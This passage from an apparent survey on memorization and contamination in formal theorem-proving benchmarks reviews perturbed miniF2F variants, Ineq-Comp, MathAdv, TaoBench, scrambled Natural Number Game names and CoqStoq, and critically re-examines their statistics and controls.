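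### Variants that change the mathematics

*Pythagoras-Prover* includes MiniF2F-ALF, a perturbed version of miniF2F's test half. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote five variants of each of the 244 problems by simplifying, generalizing or reformulating the statement, or by extracting a lemma or a single proof step. It also changed numbers and variable names. The developers used embeddings to measure how far each variant was from its original and kept the two most distant for each problem, 488 statements in all. The table shows pass@32 on the original problems and on the variants.

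| Prover | Original test half | MiniF2F-ALF | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 83.6% | −4.5 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | −4.8 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | −2.9 |

Both Pythagoras models had trained on similar variants, which another model wrote from training problems. The developers expected this training to make the models more robust and cite the 4B model's small drop as a sign that it did. But the 32B model had the same training, and its drop was slightly larger than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's.

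Comparing 88.1% with 83.6% overstates Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's drop on the variants, because the first figure comes from the Goedel developers' paper and the second from the Pythagoras team's run. The Pythagoras team also ran Goedel on the originals. Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 219 of them, including 8 that Goedel missed, and Goedel solved 1 that Pythagoras missed. Goedel therefore solved 219 − 8 + 1 = 212 originals (86.9%) in that run, and its score fell by only 3.3 points on the variants.

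The size of these losses depends on whether the variants are true and as hard as the originals. The developers compiled each variant in Lean and had a Claude model judge whether it was well-formed, but neither check shows that a statement can be proved. In one miniF2F problem, a number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, and the task is to prove that twice the number leaves remainder 1. If a rewriter changes the 3 to a 4 but leaves the conclusion unchanged, the variant still compiles but is false. Choosing the two most distant variants probably makes such errors more likely, because it favors the ones that changed most.

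The provers' lower scores on the variants seem to come from problems that none of them solved. The developers compared the two Pythagoras models with the 8B and 32B versions of Goedel-Prover-V2. All four failed on the same 22 of the 244 originals (9.0%) and the same 68 of the 488 variants (13.9%). On the remaining problems, Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 98.6% of the originals and 98.8% of the variants, and the other three also did slightly better on the variants.

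So the whole drop comes from statements that none of the four provers proved. There were 68 of these, compared with the 44 expected at the original rate. The extra 24 could be false or much harder than their originals. All four provers could also have memorized proofs of the originals, since the same proofs are public and the Pythagoras models learned from proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. Searching for counterexamples, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues did for the original benchmarks, would show how many of the 68 are false.

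The developers instead see the failures as a sign of brittle reasoning. Among the originals, the problems that at least one prover missed came mostly from the AMC and the IMO. Among the variants, about 20% of such problems came from a much easier group taken from the MATH dataset. But provers would also fail on an easy problem if its variant were false.

In *Ineq-Comp*, Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025) used variants that are certain to be true. They started from 75 inequalities that follow from standard results, such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM), and proved each one in Lean. They then changed each inequality in two ways. Duplication restates the inequality with new variables and multiplies the two copies, or adds them if the smaller sides could be negative. For positive numbers, x² + y² ≥ 2xy becomes (x² + y²)(z² + w²) ≥ 4xyzw. Substitution replaces each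 variable, for example with its square. The table shows pass@32 on the 25 problems based on AM-GM.

| Prover | Original | Duplication | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0% | 58.6% | 52.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4% | 11.7% | 45.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6% | 0.4% | 14.0% |

These drops are far larger than those on MiniF2F-ALF, but memorized Lean proofs are unlikely to be the cause because Zhao and colleagues wrote new ones. The provers mostly relied on `nlinarith`, a tactic that tries to combine squares and products of known facts, and doubling the number of variables greatly enlarges its search. A person would prove the small inequality twice and multiply the results.

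Zhao and colleagues also put the full Lean proof of the original in the prompt, which gives a model better access to the proof than memorization would. With 32 attempts, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek had distilled into Qwen went from 27% without the proof to 64% with it on duplicated problems based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. On the duplicated AM-GM problems, it went from 10.9% to 8.0%. Adapting a known proof is evidently a separate skill from recalling it. A prover would score high on the originals and low on the variants if it had memorized every original, but also if it had worked out every original by itself and was bad at combining results.

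Training can also remove a drop in score without making a prover better in general. Zhao and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-SFT further on about 8,000 machine-written proofs of variants of the 25 AM-GM problems. With 3,200 attempts, its score on the duplicated AM-GM problems rose from 4% to 56%, but it hardly improved on variants of the other 50 problems. A model that has practiced a particular kind of rewriting can therefore look robust to it. This is a reason to discount any advantage the Pythagoras models have on MiniF2F-ALF.

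### Equivalent statements and success invariance

A stricter design changes only the form of a theorem and proves that the content is the same. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, define the property that such a test measures. Let s(T) be the probability that a prover's attempt at statement T succeeds. The prover has *success invariance* if s(T) = s(T′) whenever T and T′ are equivalent, meaning that Lean tactics can turn each into the other. Here is one of their pairs, with `sorry` in place of the proofs:

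```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_405 (S : Finset ℕ)
    (h : ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ x ^ 2 + 4 * x + 4 < 20) :
    S.card = 2 := by
  sorry

theorem mathd_algebra_405_v2 (S : Finset ℕ)
    (h : ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ (x + 2) ^ 2 < 20) :
    2 = S.card := by
  sorry
```

The theorem is that the set S of positive integers x with x² + 4x + 4 < 20 has two elements, 1 and 2. The rewritten version factors x² + 4x + 4 as (x + 2)² and swaps the sides of the conclusion.

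Any two true theorems imply each other, so proving mutual implication would not be enough to establish equivalence. Olejniczak and colleagues therefore split the check into parts. To derive the original from the variant, Lean must prove each of the variant's assumptions from the original's assumptions, and then the original's conclusion from the variant's conclusion. The same must hold in the other direction.

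Their benchmark, miniF2F-rw, has 5,726 such variants of all 488 miniF2F problems. GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 for each problem and then renamed the variables in a fifth of them. The researchers checked the results by hand and discarded variants that were needlessly complicated or much simpler than the original. Most of the equivalence proofs came from simplification tactics and DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

Each prover received either the original statement or one randomly chosen variant. The table shows the scores with eight attempts. The first three provers write Lean directly, and the last three write out their reasoning first.

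| Prover | Validation half: original → variant | Loss | Test half: original → variant | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% → 51.6% | 6.1 | 51.7% → 47.4% | 4.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% → 53.9% | 4.7 | 52.9% → 49.5% | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% → 71.1% | 7.3 | 61.7% → 59.7% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, with reasoning | 78.1% → 75.9% | 2.2 | 71.0% → 68.5% | 2.5 |
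| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, with reasoning | 81.1% → 79.5% | 1.6 | 74.6% → 72.9% | 1.7 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, with reasoning | 73.4% → 70.9% | 2.5 | 68.2% → 66.5% | 1.7 |

No prover has success invariance, and all of them do better on the original wording. Memorization could explain this, but the original statements may also be written in the most natural style and therefore resemble more of the training data.

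Developers have used the validation half of miniF2F much more freely than the test half. DeepSeek, for example, trained the previous version of its prover on the validation half. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lost 5.3 points more on the validation half than on the test half, or about 13 problems. Olejniczak and colleagues take this as a sign that the prover depends on forms it encountered during development. But the difference disappears when the same model reasons first. Either reasoning lets the model overcome its dependence on memorized forms, or part of the difference is chance.

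Recall of the original wording cannot explain some of the other results. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at certain original statements but succeeded in 8 of 16, or all 16, attempts at a rewritten version. If the model had memorized proofs of these problems, the original wording should have been the easiest to prove.

Because these differences are so large, a prover can solve more theorems by dividing its attempts among several versions of each. Suppose a prover never solves one version of a theorem but solves another in 20% of attempts. If it makes eight attempts at a version chosen at random, its chance of success is half of 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 42%. If it makes four attempts at each version, its chance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

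Olejniczak and colleagues tested this with 64 attempts per problem. On the test half, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning scored 66.8% on the originals, 64.8% on a single random variant, and 68.8% when it divided the attempts among eight variants. A version of the method that works on any theorem generates variants at test time, using mathlib lemmas that can be applied in both directions. It keeps the original and the seven variants most predictable to the prover. This version raised the same prover's score on the transformed Ineq-Comp problems from 37.3% to 45.5%.

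These gains show that some failures that look like inability are due to wording. They do not measure contamination, because a prover that has memorized the idea of a proof can use it on all eight versions.

### Thirty problems rewritten by experts

*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 321 problems in 13 fields of undergraduate and graduate mathematics, some from textbooks and some contributed by experts. For 30 of them, an expert rewrote the problem by hand so that it looks different but relies on the same mathematics.

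One original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, are exactly the points with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x/2 + y ≤ 1. The rewritten version is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points.

The two versions are closely related, but the rewritten one requires more work. To prove the original, a prover only has to read off the weights, which are x/2 for (2, 0), y for (0, 1), and the remainder for (0, 0). For the rewritten version, it must also show that the triangle is convex and that every convex set containing the three points contains the triangle, or find the mathlib lemma that connects convex sets with weighted averages. A prover could therefore fail on the rewritten version without having memorized anything.

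Yuan and colleagues tested 14 systems and counted the problems on which each solved one version but not the other. The *sign test* shows whether such a split could easily arise by chance. If rewriting made no difference, the solved version of each of these problems would be equally likely to be the original or the rewrite, like a coin toss. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only the original on six problems, and there were no problems where it solved only the rewrite. The probability that all six would favor the original is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. A split of 0 to 6 would have been just as surprising, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03.

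Six other provers split 4 to 2. Of the 64 possible sequences of six coin tosses, 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 have at most two heads, and another 22 have at most two tails. A split at least this uneven would therefore occur by chance with probability 44/64, or about 0.69.

| System | Solved only the original | Solved only the rewritten version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
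| Six DeepSeek and Goedel provers | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 SFT, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 Base | 0 | 0 | none |

The p-value of 0.03 would be significant in a study of a single prover. Here, seven systems each had six problems with different outcomes, and each system had a 1 in 32 chance of a completely one-sided split. If the systems were independent, the chance of at least one such split would be 1 − (31/32)⁷, or about 20%. A standard correction for 14 tests would require a split of 10 to 0.

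A more striking result is that eleven systems did better on the originals, three did equally well on both versions, and none did better on the rewritten versions. But these results are not independent, since all the systems attempted the same 30 problems and many are variants of one another. The six identical 4-to-2 splits may come from the same six problems. Yuan and colleagues report only the counts, so readers cannot check this.

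### Edits that a model reverses

Rewriting tests for formal translation can check what a model writes as well as whether it succeeds. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) asked seven models to translate informal theorems and their proofs into Lean. They took the problems from MATH-500 and the test half of miniF2F, and changed a single number or symbol in some of the texts. A faithful translation should keep the change, even if it makes the proof wrong.

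Most models undid the edit. When the edit was in the proof, five of the seven kept it in about 6% of the outputs where Gui and colleagues could tell whether it was kept. The two systems designed for translating proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, kept it in 42% and 26%. In one problem, the edited proof included a step rewriting 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 2².

A model can restore a number without recalling the original, because knowing that 4 = 2² is enough to make the same correction. Edits to the theorem are a little more informative because the theorem defines the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed these edits in 73% to 86% of the identifiable outputs, while ProofBridge kept about 80% of them on miniF2F. However, Gui and colleagues edited only one place at a time, so a model could still infer the original theorem from the unchanged proof. A better test would change the number throughout the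 theorem and its proof, so that the new text is correct and contains no trace of the old number. If a model still wrote the old number, it would almost certainly have remembered it.

Gui and colleagues also had two models paraphrase the texts without changing the mathematics. With one paraphrase, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's rate of fully correct translations on miniF2F rose from 1.2% to 12.7%, while ProofBridge's fell from 21.3% to 17.6%. ProofBridge was ahead of Gemini on the original wording but behind it on all four paraphrases. Memorized wording could explain ProofBridge's loss but not DeepSeek's gain. A ranking based on one wording may therefore not hold for another.

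A model that writes paraphrases may accidentally change the meaning, although Gui and colleagues found no such case when they read a sample of 100. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) reduce this risk by using 60 fixed rules that make changes such as renaming a concept or rephrasing a condition, and never alter a formula. They cite a textbook for each rule to show that it preserves the meaning. The rules have limited coverage, since only 14 apply to ProofNet# and 37 to miniF2F.

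### A control for sensitivity to wording

A drop in any of these tests can come from memorization of the original wording or from general sensitivity to wording. To separate the two, researchers would have to apply the same rewriting to problems the model cannot have seen and compare the drops.

Suppose a prover's score falls from 88% to 83% when public problems are rewritten, and from 60% to 56% when unseen problems are rewritten. The prover can't have memorized the unseen problems, so its 4-point drop on them comes from sensitivity to wording and any added difficulty. Subtracting this from the 5-point drop on public problems leaves 1 point as an estimate of how much memorized wording inflated the public score. If the score on unseen problems hadn't fallen, the estimate would be 5 points. The calculation assumes that rewriting makes both sets harder by the same amount, which is more plausible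 if the problems are of similar type and difficulty.

None of the tests above includes such a control. The two halves of miniF2F are a poor substitute because many problems in the test half also have public Lean proofs. Ineq-Comp comes closer because its Lean proofs were new, and the drops were still large. This suggests that sensitivity and added difficulty can produce a big drop without any memorized formal proof. Yuan and colleagues could run a small version of the control on their existing problems by reporting results for textbook problems and newly contributed ones separately. The control could also use private problems or theorems published after the training cutoff.

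The control needs many problems. If rewriting changes the outcome on 10% of them, in either direction, the drop measured on 244 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between two such drops has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 3-point effect would be indistinguishable from noise. Reducing that standard error to 1 point would take about 2,000 problems in each set. MiniF2F-ALF has more statements than miniF2F, but variants of the same problem are not independent, so they add less information than separate problems would.

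A prover whose score does not drop on the rewritten problems may still have seen the originals, because it can remember a method even when rewriting keeps it from recalling the text. Someone who has read a solution to the problem about the set S knows to complete the square and test small values of x, and this works on both versions. In the earlier experiments with planted test items, rewording likewise removed the advantage of a memorized text (Schaeffer and colleagues) but left most of the advantage of a memorized fact (Singh).

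For the proving task, the memorized fact is often the key idea of an informal proof, such as which inequality to apply or which case to treat separately. That idea still works when the problem is reworded without changing the mathematics. Even with a good control, the difference between the two drops therefore measures only the recall that depends on wording, and the total score inflation could be considerably larger.

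## Changed names and definitions in the Natural Number Game and Tao's Analysis I

A rewritten miniF2F problem still uses mathlib's vocabulary. Olejniczak and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 to rename only variables and hypotheses, so `Finset` kept its name and every library lemma still applied. Two experiments from 2026 changed the vocabulary. In one, Lixing Li scrambled the names of the definitions and lemmas in the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial on arithmetic. The other compared exercises written using the definitions in Tao's *Analysis I* with the same exercises in mathlib's terms.

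Both experiments test whether a prover depends on mathlib's names and definitions, which is a different weakness from recalling proofs. A prover trained almost entirely on mathlib may fail on a theorem because the natural numbers have a new name or definition, even if it could prove the same theorem in mathlib's terms without having seen it. Its score on mathlib problems would not be inflated, because it would do equally well on unseen mathlib problems, but the score would be a poor guide to its performance on mathematics written outside the library.

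### The Natural Number Game with scrambled names

The Natural Number Game is an online tutorial in which beginners learn Lean by proving elementary facts about addition, multiplication, powers and inequalities. It has its own definition of the natural numbers. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025), which uses the game to test a proof-search program, counts 74 different statements in it and rates them as basic.

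*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) used 68 of these problems. The game suits the experiment because each theorem follows from the definitions and earlier theorems, all of which fit in a prompt. A model doesn't need mathlib, and the game's proofs use simple tactics such as `rw` and `induction` instead of strong ones such as `linarith`.

Li changed the name of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem character by character. A noise level λ between 0 and 1 sets the probability P of replacing a character:

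P = λ^2.5

Li used λ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which give P of about 0%, 2%, 10%, 28%, 57% and 100%. The procedure also inserted characters with probability 0.4P and deleted them with probability 0.3P, which kept the names at roughly their original length.

The first proof below shows that 0 + a = a and takes the same steps as the proof in *Proving 1+1=2 and other advanced theorems* (2023), a blog post with solutions to the game. The second is an invented example of the same theorem and proof at λ = 1.

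```lean
theorem zero_add (a : ℕ) : 0 + a = a := by
  induction a with d hd
  · rw [add_zero]
    rfl
  · rw [add_succ, hd]
    rfl

theorem q7_ebw2 (a : Tz9u) : mQ4 ⋄ a = a := by
  induction a with d hd
  · rw [pZ7v_kd]
    rfl
  · rw [h2Wsc0e, hd]
    rfl
```

In the second version, `mQ4` is zero, `⋄` is addition, and `pZ7v_kd` is the old `add_zero`, which states that a + 0 = a. A model that reproduced the published proof verbatim would fail at the first `rw`, because no lemma is called `add_zero` any more. But the prompt lists the earlier theorems with their statements, so a model that has memorized the proof's structure (induction, one rewrite for zero, two for the successor) can find the new names there.

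Five models attempted each theorem five times at each noise level, without receiving error messages from Lean. Li then ran a one-way analysis of variance for each model, which compares differences between noise levels with differences between runs at the same level.

| Model | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
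| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | below 0.0001 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy, and the other three models showed no significant change. Li classes those three as reasoning models and concludes that they can work without the cues in the names, while the two general models rely on matching familiar patterns.

The evidence for this division is uneven. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that accuracy stayed the same, and GPT-5's 0.086 is not far above it. A standard correction for testing five models would lower the threshold to 0.01, leaving only Claude's loss significant. Li plots the accuracies but does not give the numbers, so the size of the losses is hard to judge. Still, a model that could only recite published proofs would have failed almost everywhere at λ = 1, so recitation cannot explain the scores of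 the three reasoning models.

Li also found that partial scrambling sometimes hurt accuracy more than complete scrambling. If the models had lost accuracy only because they could no longer recite from memory, complete scrambling should have hurt most. Half-recognizable names may mislead them. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, similarly found that models did worse on ordinary programs when names were uninformative or misleading, and that their answers often drifted toward the meaning a false name suggested. The effect was smaller on a task that models could solve from the nearby code. The game resembles that task, since the prompt contains everything a proof needs.

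Every model took longer on the scrambled problems. Li calls this a "latency tax" and attributes it to having to reconstruct the logic. However, the time was measured from sending the query to receiving the answer, so it includes the time the model spends writing. A random string usually takes more tokens than `add_zero`, so a model that repeats such strings throughout its reasoning will be slower even if it reasons the same way.

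Li's main caveat is that scrambling leaves the structure of arithmetic intact. A type with a starting element, a successor function and an induction rule is recognizable under any name. None of the models mentioned ordinary arithmetic or tried to translate the names back, but a model may use a familiar pattern without mentioning it. Li suggests testing models on invented axioms that match no known theory.

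### Two versions of Tao's exercises

Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* builds the number systems, limits and integrals from first principles. Tao began publishing a Lean companion in May 2025. According to his notes on Reservoir's *Lean formalization of Analysis I* page, the companion leaves the exercises unproved and moves gradually from the book's definitions to mathlib's. For instance, Chapter 2 defines its own natural numbers, while later chapters use mathlib's.

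*TaoBench* takes 150 exercises from this companion and gives each in two versions. The textbook version keeps Tao's definitions. A program traced the definitions that each statement depends on, and an AI agent copied them from the source files into one file and repaired it until it compiled. The agent had to copy definitions exactly, because a model may otherwise change a definition's meaning to make the file compile, for example by defining "is a Cauchy sequence" so that it is always true.

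For the mathlib version, GPT-5.1 restated each exercise without any new definitions. About 60% of its first attempts compiled. Using web search to look up mathlib's conventions raised this to about 90%, and Lean's error messages helped it fix the rest. GPT-5.1 then compared the meaning of the two versions, and the procedure started again if they differed. Differences in meaning caused 154 rejections, and compilation errors caused 79.

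Three people who knew the material and had Lean experience then reviewed the pairs. They judged 108 fully equivalent and 31 nearly equivalent, with the same aim and method of proof but slightly different definitions. According to the main text and the *TaoBench* project page, the reviewers corrected 33 mathlib statements by hand. An appendix gives 11, the number left when the other two groups are subtracted from 150. The paper does not explain the difference. The larger figure may include corrections from a later round in which GPT-5 Pro graded the translations and a person reviewed its proposals.

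These judgments are weaker evidence of equivalence than the Lean proofs used for miniF2F-rw, so a few pairs may still differ in content and therefore in difficulty.

### The size of the gap

The specialized provers had 128 attempts per exercise and the three general models had 8.

| Model | Attempts | mathlib version | Textbook version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without reasoning | 128 | 54.7% | 38.0% | 16.7 |
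| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 70.7% | 37.3% | 33.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50.0% | 22.0% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% | 22.7 |

The specialized provers' average gap is 26 percentage points, or about 41% of their mathlib score. GPT-5.1 solved more of the textbook exercises than any specialized prover, with a sixteenth of the attempts. The developers attribute this to general models being better at using definitions given in the prompt. That fits GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but DeepSeek-V3.2, also a general model, has about as large a gap as Goedel-Prover-V2-32B.

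The gap between the textbook and mathlib versions grows with the number of definitions a prover has to take from the prompt. On the 35 exercises that need no local definitions, the models averaged 67.1% on the textbook version and 68.1% on the mathlib version. On the 41 exercises with five to nine definitions, the gap was more than 40 points. On the 34 with ten or more, the models averaged 6.4% on the textbook version and 53.4% on the mathlib version. The mathlib scores also fall, so the exercises with many definitions are somewhat harder, but that explains only a small part of the drop on the textbook version.

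The developers also list the number of solved exercises by chapter. Adding up those counts for the five specialized provers gives these averages:

| Chapter | Exercises | mathlib version | Textbook version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 64 | 76% | 26% |
| Real numbers | 25 | 61% | 66% |
| Continuous functions | 16 | 46% | 51% |
| Limits of sequences | 12 | 42% | 27% |
| Riemann integral | 9 | 38% | 29% |
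| Series | 6 | 50% | 0% |
| The other four chapters | 18 | 69% | 52% |

The set theory chapter supplies 43% of the exercises but accounts for 83% of the total gap. On the other 86 exercises, the average gap is about 8 points, and on real numbers and continuous functions the provers did slightly better with the textbook's definitions. With fewer set theory exercises, the average gap would have been much smaller.

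The developers then removed the definitions from the prompt. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 74 solved exercises to 46, Kimina-Prover-8B fell from 33 to 30, and the other three models lost 15 to 18 exercises each. The exercises that models still solved either needed no definitions or used ones close to mathlib's, such as those for the rational numbers. The proofs often avoided the point of the exercise by switching to mathlib's objects. The developers conclude that local definitions can be "actively harmful" to a prover, but every model did worse without them, so the test shows only that the definitions helped less than one might expect.

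### Causes other than unfamiliar definitions

Changing definitions also removes lemmas that a prover could otherwise use. One exercise in *TaoBench* is backwards induction, which states that if a property holds for n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and the textbook version in none. In the textbook version, m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a, and addition is a new recursive function. The prover must first prove basic facts about this order and addition, while mathlib already contains such facts for its own definitions and has tactics that use them automatically.

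Readers of the book also have earlier results to use, because it proves the usual laws of addition before the exercise. The prompt includes only what the statement needs to compile in Lean, and the developers left the search for other useful lemmas to later work. A person given the same prompt would also find the textbook version harder.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the same effect in ProofNet. The original benchmark defined a perfect set as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points. A later version uses mathlib's `Perfect`, which comes with many more existing lemmas. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove them equivalent before applying a lemma about one to the other.

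The mathlib versions may also be too easy. Much of *Analysis I* proves facts that mathlib already contains, so a prover can sometimes finish by citing the library, as ReProver did with the finite-field exercise in ProofNet. The two versions of a statement then have the same meaning but need very different amounts of work. This matters most for elementary facts, which are common in set theory.

Length could also affect the results. A textbook prompt with ten definitions is longer than a mathlib statement with none, and a proof that has to rebuild missing lemmas is longer too. The developers limited each prover's reasoning to 8,192 tokens but do not report how often a prover reached the limit.

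The textbook's definitions are not always a disadvantage. The squeeze theorem states that a function between two others with the same limit has that limit too. The textbook version uses the usual ε-δ definition of a limit, while mathlib uses *filters*, a more abstract tool that covers many kinds of limit. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved the textbook version in 2 of 128 attempts and the mathlib version in none. The difference is small but fits the results for the chapter on continuous functions. Familiarity with a definition apparently helps less when the definition makes the proof awkward.

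Human users report difficulties with the textbook version that are unrelated to training data. In August, Abramov (2025) opened a Lean forum discussion, *Repositories/forks with exercise solutions*, among people working through the companion. One participant found the Lean part "much harder than the math content". Another, Rado Kirov, wrote that the set theory chapter often requires `generalize_proofs`, a specialized tactic that three introductory Lean texts never mention. This chapter also has the largest gap.

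### Public solutions to the exercises

Memorization of Tao's code cannot explain the gap, because a prover that had memorized the companion or its solutions would score higher on the textbook version, and the gap would shrink. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came out in April 2025, a month before the companion, so it cannot have trained on Tao's code.

Newer models may have seen solutions to the exercises in training. Tao does not put solutions in the companion but invites readers to fill in their own copies, and some of these copies are public. By August 2025, Abramov had finished the exercises up to section 3.5, which is most of the set theory chapter, and was posting the solutions in *My solutions to Tao's Analysis I, formalized in Lean*. *Formalization of Tao's Analysis I in Lean 4*, a separate project that also covers the exercises, started before Tao's companion. In *Reflections on working through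 Tao's Analysis*, Rice mentions starting a solutions manual for the book in ordinary prose. Prose solutions would help a model on both versions of an exercise, while solutions that use Tao's own Lean definitions would help mainly on the textbook version.

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, solved 41 of the 64 textbook exercises on set theory, while the best specialized prover solved 25. If GPT-5.1's training data extended past the summer, it could have recalled some of these solutions. It could also be better at using unfamiliar definitions, and the published scores don't distinguish between these explanations. A future model that closes the gap on *TaoBench* will raise the same question, because more solutions will be online by then.

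### Why new definitions cost more than new names

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was tested in both experiments. Scrambled names did not significantly reduce its accuracy, while the textbook's definitions reduced it by 28 points. The comparison is rough, because *TaoBench* used the 7-billion-parameter version and Li does not state the size. But the designs differ in a way that would produce this result. In the Natural Number Game, the original problems already lack mathlib and the scrambled prompt still lists the earlier theorems, so the prover loses only the names. In *TaoBench*, the prover goes from a full library to a short list of definitions, so it loses names, familiar definitions and lemmas together.

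No one appears to have tested provers on a version of mathlib with scrambled names and every lemma still available through search. Such a test would measure the effect of names alone on harder mathematics. A prover that failed it would depend on the library's vocabulary in the strict sense.

*TaoAnalysisBench* (2026), a larger dataset that its developers have posted on Hugging Face, makes it possible to separate the effect of missing lemmas from that of unfamiliar definitions. It contains 593 exercises from Tao's companion in three versions. Two correspond to the pair in *TaoBench*. The third keeps Tao's definitions but loads the companion's own sections and marks about 1,500 of their lemmas for use by automatic tactics. If a prover scores almost as well on this version as on the mathlib version, missing lemmas caused most of the gap. If it scores about the same as on the plain textbook version,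 the definitions are the more likely obstacle. The dataset's page gives no scores, and the *TaoBench* project page lists no models newer than those in the table above.

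## Software verification proofs in Rocq and Why3

The exercises from Tao's book give a prover a short list of unfamiliar definitions, while a large software verification project has thousands of its own definitions and lemmas. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler with a Rocq proof that its output behaves as the source program specifies. The proof code is eight times as long as the compiler.

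Software verification benchmarks mostly take their theorems from finished public projects, so nearly every test theorem has a complete human-written proof on GitHub, often an old one. For miniF2F, by contrast, researchers had to search for published formal proofs and found them for some of the problems. A model trained on the GitHub code may have memorized the tested proof, or only the project's lemmas and proof conventions, which any programmer joining the project would learn.

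### CoqStoq and its later users

*Rango* (Thompson, Saavedra and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoqStoq, a collection of 196,929 theorems from 2,226 GitHub projects. Its test set, the standard Rocq test of this kind, has 10,396 theorems from 12 projects, and 6,091 of them (59%) come from CompCert. About 92% of the human proofs take 30 steps or fewer.

Thompson and colleagues trained their prover, Rango, on the remaining projects after removing every file that contained a theorem identical to a test theorem. However, Rango builds on a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose pretraining data DeepSeek has not disclosed. The 12 test projects are older than that model's cutoff, so its pretraining data may include them.

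One experiment compared the original Rango with a version retrained on a random selection of files, which included other files from the test projects but not the tested proofs. On 500 theorems, the score rose from 32.0% to 36.8% with retraining. For a version that could not look up lemmas and proofs in the project, it rose from 17.8% to 25.4%. A general model trained on CompCert's repository could have a similar advantage on most of CoqStoq without having memorized any of the test proofs.

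Later users of CoqStoq, such as Sun and colleagues, have guarded mainly against leaks during the test. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* does the same, and does not list training data among its threats to validity. Its results contain some evidence against recall. Six open-weight models had one attempt at each of 100 theorems and always chose the most probable next token, the setting in which memorized text is easiest to reproduce. The best model proved 12 theorems, and no model proved any of the 23 whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. But many attempts failed for trivial reasons. One model produced 93 syntax errors and another had 98 answers cut off, so their low scores are little evidence of what they had memorized.

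### Projects newer than the model

Thompson and colleagues also tested Rango on two projects that first appeared on GitHub after the base model's cutoff, Coq-BB5 and PnVRocqLib. They compared it with two older tools, neither of which uses a language model pretrained on web text. Tactician reuses tactics from similar situations in earlier proofs, and Proverbot9001 uses small neural networks.

| Prover | CoqStoq test set (10,396 theorems) | Two newer projects (1,171 theorems) | Change in points |
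|---|---|---|---|
| Rango | 32.0% | 30.1% | −1.9 |
| Tactician | 24.8% | 28.3% | +3.5 |
| Proverbot9001 | 19.3% | 18.5% | −0.8 |

Rango's loss is small, but Tactician gained 3.5 points on the newer projects. If those projects were easier for both by the same amount, Rango should have gained 3.5 points too, which would put the inflation of its CoqStoq score at 5.4 points. Using Proverbot9001 for the comparison instead gives an estimate of 1.1 points.

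Two projects are too few to decide between these estimates. Rango's lead over Tactician ranges from −1.5 to 9.8 points across the 12 older projects, and its leads on the two newer ones, 4.8 and −0.3 points, fall within that range. Still, this comparison controls for difficulty, unlike most date-based tests.

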